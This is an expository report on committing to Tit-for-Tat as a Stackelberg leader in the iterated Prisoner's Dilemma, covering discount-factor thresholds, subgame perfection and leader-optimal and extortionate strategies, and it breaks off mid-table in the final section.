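# Tit-for-Tat as a Leader's Commitment in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma

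## The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, leaders and followers

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, yet both are better off if neither is selfish than if both are. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later named it, using a story about two arrested suspects who must each decide whether to testify against the other. When the same two players play repeatedly, each can respond to the other's earlier moves. One simple strategy is Tit-for-Tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's previous move. This report is about what happens when one player commits to Tit-for-Tat before play begins and the other, knowing this, looks for the most profitable reply.

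### The game and its payoffs

Each player chooses to cooperate (C) or to defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. In the usual version the payoffs are these, with the row player's listed first:

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard names: the temptation T = 5 for a lone defector, the reward R = 3 for mutual cooperation, the punishment P = 1 for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S = 0 for a lone cooperator.

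The first of the game's two defining conditions is T > R > P > S. Against a cooperator, defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. Against a defector, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defection is therefore *dominant*, meaning it is better whatever the other player does. But if both players defect, each gets 1, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984) gives the example of two industrial nations with trade barriers against each other's exports. Both would gain if both removed their barriers, yet each is better off keeping its own, whatever the other does.

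The second condition, 2R > T + S (here 6 > 5), matters once the game repeats. Without it, two players could do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other, and it would no longer be clear what cooperating meant. With these payoffs, taking turns gives each player an average of 2.5 a round, while steady cooperation gives 3.

The payoff scale is arbitrary. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change how choices compare, so results from one scale also hold on another.

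### Repetition, strategies and best responses

Repetition alone does not sustain cooperation. Suppose both players know that they will play exactly 200 rounds. Both defect in round 200 because there are no later rounds to influence. Nothing done in round 199 can then affect round 200, so both defect in round 199 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This reasoning fails when the players cannot tell which round will be the last, so most of the theory assumes an indefinite number of rounds.

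Adding up payoffs over such a game requires a weight for future payoffs. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. Axelrod argues that δ should be less than 1 because people care less about later payoffs and because there is always some chance that the players will not meet again. For a player with no impatience, δ is therefore the probability of another round. A payoff of 1 in every round is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9 that is 10, so a payoff of 3 in every round is worth 30.

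A *strategy* in the repeated game is a rule that specifies what to do after every possible history of play. "Always defect" is a strategy, and so is "cooperate until the other player first defects, then defect forever", which is called grim trigger. A strategy may also involve chance or depend on elaborate statistics about the other player.

A *best response* to a given strategy is one that earns at least as much against it as any other would. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. In the single-round game, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. For the repeated game, Axelrod proves that if δ is high enough, no strategy is best regardless of what the other player does. For example, the best response to a player who always defects is always to defect, but a patient player does best against grim trigger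 by never defecting. Because a player's best response depends on the other's strategy, someone who can choose and announce a strategy has some power over the other's behaviour.

### Tit-for-Tat and the tournaments

Tit-for-Tat belongs to a small family of strategies that depend only on the other player's last move. The textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* describes these *reactive strategies* by two numbers (p, q), where p is the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated and q is the probability of cooperating after the other player defected. Always cooperating is (1, 1), always defecting is (0, 0), and Tit-for-Tat, which opens by cooperating, is (1, 0).

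Tit-for-Tat became famous through two computer tournaments. Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for the first, reported in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). Fourteen entries and a program that chose at random each played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. Anatol Rapoport's entry, Tit-for-Tat, was the simplest and had the highest average score, 504 points a match. Unbroken mutual cooperation would have given 600. Axelrod published the results and invited entries for a second tournament, which had 63 programs. He based the length of the games on a 0.00346 chance of ending after each move (a δ of about 0.997), so that there was no known last round. Rapoport submitted Tit-for-Tat again, and it won again.

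The second result holds up fairly well. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code to run and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-Tat came first in about 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry, a more elaborate relative of Tit-for-Tat, won 31%, so different random numbers might have produced a different winner. The original field also suited Tit-for-Tat, since its entrants cooperated 75% of the time on average. When Knight and colleagues put all the original programs into a field of 272, Borufsen's ranked highest of them, at 16th. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across diverse settings.

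How a tournament keeps score also matters. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) point out in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* that Tit-for-Tat can never outscore the player it faces. It defects alone only when the other player returns to cooperating after defecting, and that player already collected 5 points against 0 when it first switched to defection. So Tit-for-Tat finishes each match either level or exactly 5 points behind. It won the first tournament on total points without winning a single match. Rapoport and colleagues also re-ran that tournament on paper in two stages, with three groups of five and a final among the group winners. Tit-for-Tat won in only 11% of all possible groupings.

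These results are averages against many programs, most of which were not trying to find the best reply to Tit-for-Tat. The score table that Rapoport and colleagues reprint shows how far some were from it. In the first tournament, five programs, including the random one, scored between 230 and 442 points in their 200 rounds against Tit-for-Tat, when they would have scored 600 by cooperating throughout. Their mistakes lowered Tit-for-Tat's average as well as their own. A single opponent who knows the rule and adapts to it would not make those mistakes, so the tournament rankings, robust or not, are weak evidence about what Tit-for-Tat achieves against such an opponent.

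### Leaders and followers

In that problem the two players have different roles. The *leader* fixes a strategy for the whole game before play and does not revise it. The *follower* learns what the strategy is and chooses a best response. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who used the idea to study a firm that sets its output before its rival does. It also fits a security service that must settle on a pattern of patrols knowing that attackers will study it. The leader's problem is to pick the strategy whose best response suits the leader best, and the payoff this yields is the *Stackelberg value*. (If the follower has two equally good replies, the usual convention is that it picks the one the leader prefers.)

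*Commitment* means being bound to the chosen strategy, even when following it lowers the player's own payoff. Axelrod expressly excluded it by assuming in his book that players cannot make enforceable threats or commitments, so each must consider every strategy the other might use. A committed Tit-for-Tat player therefore faces an easier situation than the one Axelrod studied, and results for one situation do not automatically hold for the other.

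*Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2023) illustrates the effect of commitment with an example of two friends choosing a restaurant. Each has a different favourite. If they eat together, the friend whose favourite they chose gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they eat apart, both get 0. The game has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, one at each restaurant, and the payoffs don't determine which will occur. If one friend, the leader, can commit to going to their favourite, the other does best by going there too, and the leader gets 2.

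The same problem is larger in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has many equilibria. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain as an equilibrium any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each of them more than 1, the amount a player can guarantee by always defecting. These pairs include 3 each from mutual cooperation and many unequal payoffs. Perpetual mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Babajanyan, Melkikh and Allahverdyan (2019), in *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game*, consider it a weakness of the theorem that it gives no guidance on which equilibrium to expect. When a leader commits to a known rule, the only remaining question is which reply is best for the follower.

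### Committing to a move and committing to a rule

The restaurant trick fails in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the leader commits to cooperating with probability p. A follower who cooperates gets 3p on average, while one who defects gets 5p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Defecting is better by 1 + p, so the follower defects whatever p is, and gains more from doing so as p rises. The leader then gets 0 when cooperating and 1 when defecting, an average of 1 − p, and does best by setting p to zero. The Stackelberg value is therefore 1, which is what each player would get without a leader.

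Here the leader cannot make its own behaviour depend on the follower's. Babajanyan and colleagues make this possible by changing the order of play. The follower moves first, and the leader responds to that move by a rule it announced beforehand. In their model the leader always defects if the follower defects, and cooperates with some announced probability if the follower cooperates.

It helps to allow for any reaction, written as a pair (p, q) as before, except that the leader now responds to the move the follower has just made in the same round. A follower who cooperates expects 3p, and one who defects expects 1 + 4q. The follower therefore cooperates whenever

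3p > 1 + 4q.

If the leader ignores what the follower does, then p = q and the inequality can never hold, which is the failed case again. If the leader copies the follower, (1, 0), it reads 3 > 1. Five possible commitments compare as follows:

| Leader's commitment (p, q) | Follower gets by cooperating | Follower gets by defecting | Follower's choice | Leader gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | D | 1 |
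| Toss a coin (½, ½) | 1.5 | 3 | D | 0.5 |
| Always cooperate (1, 1) | 3 | 5 | D | 0 |
| Copy the follower (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | C | 3 |
| Copy defection, return cooperation 40% of the time (0.4, 0) | 1.2 | 1 | C | 4.2 |

The first three rows are commitments to a move, possibly a randomised one. In the last two the leader commits to a rule of response, and only there does the follower cooperate. The coin-tossing leader even returns cooperation more often than the leader in the bottom row does, and gets defection for it, because it returns defection with cooperation just as often. What moves the follower is the difference between the two reactions. (The bottom row also shows that plain copying is not the most profitable rule for a selfish leader.)

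The leader must both condition its move on the follower's and commit to doing so. A leader who sees the follower cooperate but has not committed to a response will defect, since that earns 5 points instead of 3. A follower who expects this defects from the start. The hard part of the copying rule is therefore returning cooperation, because the leader must give up 2 points to keep its word. Babajanyan and colleagues suggest that the leader might do so to avoid a loss of prestige, or because the follower can retaliate in later rounds.

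They trace conditional probabilistic commitment to Thomas Schelling, the economist and bargaining theorist, and the plain copying version to Nigel Howard, who analysed it in his theory of metagames (games in which players choose reactions to each other's choices). At the start of his book, Axelrod ruled out both Schelling's commitments and Howard's option of making the same choice that the other player is about to make, on the grounds that neither is available in many real situations.

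Howard's option requires the leader to see the follower's move before making its own, but in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma the two players choose at the same time. Repetition provides a substitute, because by the second round both players know what happened in the first. Tit-for-Tat applies the copying rule one round late. This delay lets the follower defect against a cooperating leader and get 5 before the leader responds. The threat of that response deters the follower only if it cares enough about future rounds.

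In a repeated game, a leader commits to a whole policy, which can respond to the follower's earlier moves in a way that a single simultaneous move cannot. Gerstgrasser and Parkes use the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to explain what a Stackelberg leader can do in a game played over time. The leader might commit to Tit-for-Tat, "in turn leading the follower to cooperate".

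## Why cooperation is the best reply to a committed Tit-for-Tat player

A follower facing a leader committed to Tit-for-Tat has infinitely many possible plans. For example, it could defect every seventh round, or cooperate until it has 50 points and defect from then on. To show that cooperation is the best reply, one has to show that no other plan scores higher. This is easier than it sounds because Tit-for-Tat responds only to the follower's previous move.

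### Two states

The leader's next move depends only on the follower's last move. So at the start of a round, the only fact about the past that matters to the follower is whether it cooperated or defected last time. If it cooperated, or if the game is just starting, the leader is about to cooperate and the follower is in good standing. If it defected, the leader is about to defect and the follower is in bad standing. The follower's move then earns a payoff and fixes its standing for the next round:

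| Follower's standing | Follower's move | Follower gets | Leader gets | Standing next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | C | 3 | 3 | Good |
| Good | D | 5 | 0 | Bad |
| Bad | C | 0 | 5 | Good |
| Bad | D | 1 | 1 | Bad |

The follower faces a small Markov decision process, a problem in which the current state and the chosen action determine the payoff and the next state (or the probability of each possible next state). Because the leader has committed to Tit-for-Tat, the follower can treat the leader as a fixed part of the environment and plan without guessing what the leader will do.

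A follower in good standing faces the same future in round 80 as in round 1, so a move that is best in good standing once is best there every time. The same holds for bad standing. Randomising doesn't help, since a mixture of two moves is worth the average of the two and never more than the better one. The follower therefore needs only one fixed choice for each standing. That gives four combinations, but two of them look identical in play, because a follower that cooperates in good standing never falls into bad standing and never uses its choice there. Three plans remain:

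- Always cooperate, for 3, 3, 3, …, which is worth 3/(1 − δ).
- Always defect, for 5, 1, 1, …, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ).
- Alternate, defecting first, for 5, 0, 5, 0, …, which is worth 5/(1 − δ²) because the 5s arrive every second round.

Axelrod proves his theorem about Tit-for-Tat by the same reduction to two states. The method also extends to more complicated leaders. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, treated any rule that depends on a fixed number of past rounds and always gives both moves some chance of being played. They averaged payoffs over an endless game instead of discounting them, and proved that the follower always has a best reply without randomising. The result fails when a single strategy plays against several opponents, as in a tournament.

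Against Tit-for-Tat, the follower can find its best reply by comparing three numbers. If the leader's rule is more elaborate, the follower may be unable to work out its best reply at all. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns (2024), in *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that finding a best reply is in general computationally hard, even when the leader's program runs quickly.

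### How patient the follower must be

Always cooperating is at least as good as always defecting when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. Always cooperating is at least as good as alternating when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5/(1 − δ²).

Since 1 − δ² is (1 − δ)(1 + δ), this becomes 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, so δ must be at least 2/3. Cooperation has to beat both alternatives, so the larger number is the one that counts. With the payoffs left as letters, the same steps give

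δ ≥ max{(T − R)/(T − P), (T − R)/(R − S)},

which is max{1/2, 2/3} = 2/3 here. Axelrod stated this as a condition for a whole population of Tit-for-Tat players to resist newcomers with other strategies. In a note he adds that it can equally describe one player's commitment: if one player is bound to Tit-for-Tat, another can do no better than to play Tit-for-Tat too exactly when the condition holds.

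The second fraction describes a follower that defects once and then returns to cooperating. It gains T − R = 2 points now and loses R − S = 3 points in the next round, when it cooperates while the leader punishes it. Because the loss comes a round later, it deters the follower only if 3δ is at least 2. A follower that never returns to cooperating gains the same 2 points and then loses R − P = 2 points in every later round.

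The first fraction is below 1 because R > P, and the second is below 1 because 2R > T + S. Both conditions are part of the game's definition, so a sufficiently patient follower will cooperate with Tit-for-Tat in any Prisoner's Dilemma.

These are the three plans' values to followers of differing patience:

| δ | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 | 5.21 | Always defect |
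| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 6.67 | Alternate |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.81 | Alternate |
| 2/3 | 9 | 7 | 9 | Cooperate or alternate |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 26.3 | Always cooperate |

The row for δ = 0.6 shows why testing only permanent defection as an alternative is not enough. Cooperating beats permanent defection by 7.5 to 6.5, but alternating beats both. Alternation has a lower average payoff than cooperation, but it wins at this level of patience because the 5 comes first. Defecting is profitable here only if the follower returns to cooperation after one round. If it defected twice before returning, it would gain 2 points at the start but lose 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.36 = 2.28 points later.

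Teaching materials often take the shortcut of comparing always cooperating only with always defecting. Georges does this in a lecture note, *Cooperation in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, finding a threshold of 1/2 for payoffs of T = 3, R = 2 and P = 1, and describes the result as a more modest claim than the full one. A Northwestern University handout, *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and also checks the remaining plans, including defecting for any number of rounds before returning to cooperation. Every check gives 1/2, but this is a coincidence of the payoffs. The thresholds for permanent defection and alternation are equal whenever T + S = R + P, which holds for 3, 2, 1, 0 but not for 5, 3, 1, 0, where the sums are 5 and 4. Whenever T + S is larger, alternation has the higher threshold.

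With the payoffs used here, the follower switches from always defecting to alternating at δ = 1/4, where it becomes worth giving up 1 point in bad standing (taking 0 instead of 1) to gain 4 points in the next round (5 instead of 1). It switches from alternating to cooperating at δ = 2/3, and its behaviour does not change at δ = 1/2. A leader that has misjudged its follower's patience and faces an alternator receives 0 and 5 by turns, so committing to Tit-for-Tat still earns it an average of 2.5 points a round.

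A threshold of 2/3 is not very demanding. If the follower values future payoffs as much as present ones, δ is just the probability of another round and the expected length of the game is 1/(1 − δ), so cooperation is the best reply if the follower expects at least three rounds in total. The leader's patience doesn't matter, provided that it is bound to its rule, because only the follower's δ enters the calculation.

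### The comparison with grim trigger

A follower needs less patience to cooperate with grim trigger than with Tit-for-Tat. After one defection the leader never cooperates again, so the follower can get at most 1 in each later round. This rules out alternation, leaving a choice between always cooperating and always defecting. The threshold for δ is therefore (T − R)/(T − P), or 1/2. A follower with δ = 0.6 cooperates with grim trigger but alternates against Tit-for-Tat.

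If the follower's discount factor δ is below 1/2, no rule that opens with cooperation can sustain unbroken mutual cooperation. Axelrod's argument is that the follower can defect in every round, earning 5 in the first and at least 1 in each later round, whatever the leader does after the first. This guarantees the follower at least 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which is more than steady cooperation yields when δ < 1/2.

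Punishments of fixed length fall between the two rules. The leader defects for k rounds after a defection and then returns to cooperating, whatever the follower has done in the meantime. The Northwestern handout gives thresholds for δ of about 0.618 for two rounds of punishment and 0.544 for three. They are the same for the payoffs used here, because the gain from defecting and the loss in each round of punishment both double, from 1 to 2. A single round of punishment does not deter defection at any δ below 1, because the follower gets 5 and then 1, which is the same total as 3 and 3 but with more of it in the first round.

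Tit-for-Tat deters defection with a single round of punishment because the follower can leave bad standing only by cooperating while the leader defects. In that round the follower gets 0, rather than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. Losing this extra point makes one round of punishment enough to deter a follower with δ ≥ 2/3.

Grim trigger has a lower threshold, but it never cooperates again after a defection. At δ = 0.9, if the follower defects once, even by mistake, the value of the rest of the game falls from 30 to 10 for each player. The follower also can't test for grim trigger safely. Powers and Shoham, in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, consider a follower that doesn't know whether it faces grim trigger or a leader that always cooperates. The two behave identically until the follower defects. Defecting reveals which one it faces, but if it is grim trigger,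 the follower has already lost the payoff from continued cooperation. No learning method can therefore do as well as the best reply against both. Against Tit-for-Tat, a follower that defects once and then returns to cooperation loses 3δ − 2 points, or 0.7 at δ = 0.9.

### A known last round

If two uncommitted players know that the game will last exactly N rounds, their cooperation unravels backwards from the last round. A leader's commitment prevents most of this unraveling. Collina and colleagues work through the case with the payoffs used here, no discounting, and a leader who commits to grim trigger.

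The follower will defect in round N, since the leader has no later round in which to respond. By cooperating until then it earns 3(N − 1) + 5 = 3N + 2. Suppose instead that it first defects in some earlier round t. It has 3(t − 1) points by then, gets 5 in round t, and can get no more than 1 in each of the N − t rounds that are left:

3(t − 1) + 5 + (N − t) = N + 2t + 2.

The latest such t is N − 1, which gives the follower 3N points, 2 fewer than defecting only in the last round. Never defecting also gives 3N. A best-responding follower therefore defects only in the last round, and the leader earns 3(N − 1). In a game of 200 rounds, the leader gets 597 points and the follower gets 602. If both had defected throughout, each would have got 200.

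The unravelling argument starts from the claim that both players will defect in round N no matter what has happened. That claim is false for a committed leader, which cooperates in round N if the follower has cooperated until then. This gives the follower a reason to cooperate in round N − 1. The leader cooperates in round N even though it can foresee that the follower will defect, and defecting too would earn it 1 instead of 0. If the leader could reconsider in round N, it would defect. The follower would anticipate this and defect in round N − 1, and cooperation would unravel. By committing, the leader gives up 1 point in the last round to earn 3 instead of 1 in each of the others, and it never has to carry out its threat to retaliate.

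A commitment to Tit-for-Tat brings the leader the same 3(N − 1). In every round but the last, the follower gains 2 points by leaving good standing and must then either pay 3 to return or lose at least 2 in each remaining round. A defection in the last round but one looks closest to paying, but it yields 5 + 1 over the final two rounds, against 3 + 5 for waiting. The advantage of grim trigger was that it deterred less patient followers, and a follower that does not discount at all is as patient as can be. (Collina and colleagues also show that harsher commitments would pay the leader more.)

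### Commitment and equilibrium

Most textbook treatments of Tit-for-Tat cover two players who both use it without being committed to it. Here one player is committed, but the first step of the analysis looks the same. In the textbook case, if both players have δ ≥ 2/3, each player's Tit-for-Tat is a best response to the other's, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

Game theorists usually ask for more in a game played over time. A *subgame-perfect* equilibrium is one in which the strategies remain best responses to each other after every possible history, including histories that would arise only if somebody departed from the plan. The point of the requirement is to exclude threats that a player would not want to carry out when the moment came. For Tit-for-Tat there are four situations to check, according to what the two players did in the previous round. In each of them a player can follow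 the rule, or depart from it for one round and follow it afterwards:

| Previous round (own move, other's move) | Tit-for-Tat prescribes | Value of following it | Value of departing once | Following is best if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | C | 3/(1 − δ) | 5/(1 − δ²) | δ ≥ 2/3 |
| C, D | D | 5/(1 − δ²) | 3/(1 − δ) | δ ≤ 2/3 |
| D, C | C | 5δ/(1 − δ²) | 1/(1 − δ) | δ ≥ 1/4 |
| D, D | D | 1/(1 − δ) | 5δ/(1 − δ²) | δ ≤ 1/4 |

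The middle rows describe the two players after a single defection. Under Tit-for-Tat, the victim defects next while the culprit goes back to cooperating. Because each copies the other's last move, they then swap roles every round forever. The victim could prevent this by cooperating instead of punishing. At δ = 0.9, punishing is worth 26.3 to the victim and forgiving is worth 30. The same comparison kept the players cooperating at the start, but punishing is worthwhile only if the inequality is reversed. A player patient enough not to start the alternation by defecting first is also too patient to want to start it as a punishment. Game Theory 101's *Tit-for-Tat Isn't Subgame Perfect* makes the same point about the reversed inequality.

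After mutual defection, the rule does even worse. It has both players defect forever, which is worth 10 to each at δ = 0.9. A player who instead cooperates once gets 0 in that round and starts the alternation from the losing side, but this is still worth 23.7 in total.

The four conditions cannot all hold, since δ would have to equal both 2/3 and 1/4. So with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a pair of Tit-for-Tat players is not in subgame-perfect equilibrium at any discount factor. Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, found the exact conditions for such an equilibrium. When both players have the same payoffs, T + S must equal R + P, and the players must share a discount factor with one particular value. The payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 satisfy the condition on the sums, and the Northwestern handout accordingly shows that Tit-for-Tat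 is subgame perfect only at δ = 1/2. At that discount factor, every sequence of moves is an equally good reply to Tit-for-Tat, so the players have no positive reason to follow the rule. Georges mistakenly claims in a lecture note that a pair of Tit-for-Tat players is subgame perfect whenever the discount factor is high enough.

Kalai and colleagues also proved a more general result about pairs of strategies in which one player responds only to the other's past moves. If such a pair remains subgame perfect over even a small range of the other player's discount factors, then both players always defect. Uncommitted players who want robust cooperation therefore need rules that also respond to their own past moves. The Northwestern handout gives one such rule, a version of grim trigger in which a defection by either player makes both defect permanently. It is subgame perfect when δ ≥ 1/2.

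This is not a problem for a committed leader. Subgame perfection requires that a player would still want to follow its rule after a defection, but a committed player must follow the rule whether or not it wants to. It will punish even when forgiving would give it a higher payoff, so the follower has to treat the punishment as certain. The follower therefore needs a best reply to a fixed rule, which the two-state table shows.

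A patient follower should cooperate whatever its standing, which is slightly different from playing Tit-for-Tat itself. At δ = 0.9, a follower in bad standing does best to cooperate, taking 0 for one round and 3 in every round after that, which is worth 27. A follower that played Tit-for-Tat would answer the leader's punishment with another defection and set off the alternation, which is worth 23.7.

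The leader loses nothing by punishing such a follower, because it collects 5 by defecting while the follower cooperates. Returning cooperation is harder, as with the copying rule. The leader is tempted to defect in every round, since the follower would keep cooperating for a while anyway, whereas the leader may never have occasion to punish.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for leading with Tit-for-Tat can now be set out in full:

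1. The follower knows the leader's rule, or can learn it from play.
2. The follower can tell what its own moves cause: it understands that the leader's next move depends on its own present one.
3. The follower values the future enough, which with these payoffs means δ ≥ 2/3.
4. The leader keeps to the rule for the whole game.
5. Therefore always cooperating is a best reply, and for δ above 2/3 every best reply produces unbroken cooperation. The leader gets 3 a round.

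The conclusion depends on the assumptions that the follower wants only to maximize its own total, that the game has no known last round, and that both players see and carry out moves without mistakes. Given these assumptions, it follows by arithmetic, so any serious disagreement must be about whether they hold for a given leader and follower.

The second premise is the easiest to overlook, because a player can know a great deal about its opponent's behaviour and still fail to meet it. Powers and Shoham describe a follower that treats the leader as *stationary*, meaning that the leader cooperates with some fixed probability whatever the follower does. Defection is the best reply to any such leader. Against Tit-for-Tat, this follower therefore defects for ever and averages 1 point a round, where cooperating would have brought it 3. (Their example sets T at 4 instead of 5, which makes no difference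 to these averages.)

The same mistake appears in *regret*, a standard measure of a learning method's performance. Regret is how much more a player would have earned by always playing the best single move, if the opponent's moves had stayed the same. Suppose a follower has cooperated with Tit-for-Tat for 100 rounds and earned 300 points. The leader cooperated in all 100 rounds, so by this measure constant defection would have earned 500, and the follower's regret is 200. In reality, the leader would have stopped cooperating after the first round, and constant defection would have earned 5 + 99 = 104. A follower that chooses its moves to reduce regret would therefore move away from the best reply because of an estimate that is nearly 400 points too high. Learning methods differ in whether they make this error.

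If the third premise fails completely, knowing the leader's rule does not make the follower cooperate. Suppose the follower cares only about the present round, so that δ = 0. Even if it is certain that the leader will keep playing Tit-for-Tat and understands what its defection will bring about, it defects in every round. In good standing it gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, and in bad standing it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The leader gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every round after that.

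A harsher threat would not help, because every threat in this game concerns later rounds, and this follower gives them no weight. Against it, the leader can do no better than defect from the start and earn 1 per round, the Stackelberg value of the single-round game. Collina and colleagues note that most research on leaders who must learn their followers' payoffs assumes short-sighted followers like this one and uses the single-round value as its benchmark. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that assumption removes any gain the leader could get from repetition. The leader could get such a follower to cooperate only by responding within the same round, before the payoffs are settled, as it can when the follower moves first.

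## What a self-interested leader would commit to instead

A leader that commits to Tit-for-Tat earns 3 a round from a patient follower. The follower also earns 3, but it would cooperate for much less, because refusing gets it only about 1. A leader that cares only about its own payoff can take most of that difference. In the copying game, where the leader responds to the follower's move within the same round, the leader earned 4.2 by returning cooperation only 40% of the time.

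### The most a leader can get

Collina and colleagues calculate the highest payoff a leader can get in a repeated game without discounting. They start from the follower's *threat value*, the lowest payoff the leader can force on a follower that best-responds. Here it is 1, which a player can guarantee by always defecting.

Whatever strategies the players use, each of the four outcomes makes up some fraction of the rounds. Call these fractions a(CC), a(CD), a(DC) and a(DD), with the leader's move first. The leader wants to maximise

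3a(CC) + 0a(CD) + 5a(DC) + 1a(DD)

while the follower gets at least its threat value,

3a(CC) + 5a(CD) + 0a(DC) + 1a(DD) ≥ 1,

and the fractions add up to 1, with none below zero. This is a *linear program*: both the quantity to maximise and the constraints are weighted sums. It is small enough to solve by hand. The leader would most like to defect on a cooperating follower in every round, for 5 points against 0. To bring the follower up to 1, it has to replace some of those rounds with something better for the follower:

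| Replacement for one DC round | Leader loses | Follower gains | Leader's cost per point given |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| CD | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| DD | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Mutual cooperation raises the follower's payoff with the smallest loss to the leader per point gained. The leader should therefore cooperate with the follower in a third of the rounds and defect while the follower cooperates in the other two thirds. The follower then averages 1 per round and the leader 13/3, or about 4.33.

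The leader's payoff has the same limit in the copying game. A leader that always answers defection with defection needs to cooperate in response to cooperation just over a third of the time to make cooperating worthwhile for the other player. As that frequency falls toward a third, the leader's payoff approaches 13/3.

### Making the follower go along

To turn a set of fractions into a strategy, Collina and colleagues have the leader announce a schedule of both players' moves for the whole game. If the follower ever departs from the schedule, the leader defects in every remaining round.

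Their simplest example splits a game of N rounds in half. The leader defects throughout the first half, then cooperates throughout the second if the follower has cooperated so far. The follower's best reply is to cooperate until the last round and defect there, which gives it 3N/2 + 2 points and the leader 4N − 3. In a game of 200 rounds, the leader gets 797 and the follower 302, compared with 597 and 602 under Tit-for-Tat. The follower still does better than the 200 points it would get by defecting from the start.

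The schedule has to put the follower's worst rounds first and its best rounds last, because a threat works only while the follower still has something to lose. Suppose the leader instead cooperated for the first 100 rounds and then asked the follower to accept 100 rounds of exploitation. The follower would cooperate for 99 rounds and defect from round 100 on, earning 297 + 5 + 100 = 402, while the leader would get only 397. The leader can also ask for too much. If it defects in all but the last round, the follower can earn at most 5 points by obeying, so in a long game it would defect from the start.

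In a longer worked example, Collina and colleagues build a schedule for 11 rounds from the solution of the linear program:

| Rounds | Leader | Follower | Leader's points | Follower's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | D | C | 30 | 0 |
| 7–9 | C | C | 9 | 9 |
| 10–11 | C | D | 0 | 10 |
| Total | | | 39 | 19 |

The first nine rounds have the ideal proportions. The last two are "treats", in which the leader gets nothing, that keep the follower obedient until the end. The leader averages 39/11, or about 3.55, and the follower 19/11, or about 1.73. (The average printed in the paper is equivalent to 40/11 because its sum includes a point for the leader in each of the last two rounds and also contains an addition error.) The follower would have got 11 points in total by defecting from the start, so the leader doesn't need to offer it 19. Eight rounds of exploitation, two of mutual cooperation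 and one treat would give the leader 46 points and the follower exactly 11. That plan relies on the convention that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers.

Collina and colleagues designed the method for general games and prove that its shortfall from the ceiling shrinks in proportion to 1/N. *Optimal Machine Strategies to Commit to in Two-Person Repeated Games* (Zuo and Tang, 2015) had already given a linear program for the leader's best commitment in endless games where both players use automata, devices whose internal state determines their next move. The program's optimal value is also 13/3, so 13/3 is the Stackelberg value in endless play without discounting.

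An impatient follower would not sit through a long run of zeros in return for later rewards. The leader can deal with this by spreading the good rounds out. Suppose it cooperates with probability x in each round as long as the follower has always cooperated, and defects for ever after the first defection. An obedient follower expects 3x a round. One that defects expects 1 + 4x in that round and 1 in every later round. Obeying is a best reply when

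x ≥ 1/(4δ − 1).

At δ = 0.9, the leader has to cooperate only 38% of the time, and its average payoff is 4.23. At δ = 2/3, the lowest δ at which Tit-for-Tat secures cooperation, the leader has to cooperate 60% of the time, and its average payoff is 3.8. At δ = 1/2, it must always cooperate, and the rule becomes grim trigger. So whenever Tit-for-Tat secures cooperation, some harsher rule also does and gives the leader a higher average payoff.

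### Extortion with one round of memory

These plans depend on a schedule or a permanent threat. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a leader can do nearly as well while remembering only the previous round. A *memory-one strategy* consists of a first move, which doesn't affect the average payoff in an endless game, and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round. Press and Dyson found that a player can choose these probabilities so that the two players' average payoffs satisfy a fixed linear equation, whatever the other player does. They called such strategies *zero-determinant*, after a step in their proof.

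Call a player's payoff above 1 its surplus. An *extortionate* strategy makes the leader's surplus a fixed multiple of the follower's. Press and Dyson's example uses a multiple, or extortion factor, of 3:

| Previous round (leader, follower) | Leader's surplus minus 3 × follower's surplus | Leader cooperates next with probability |
|---|---|---|
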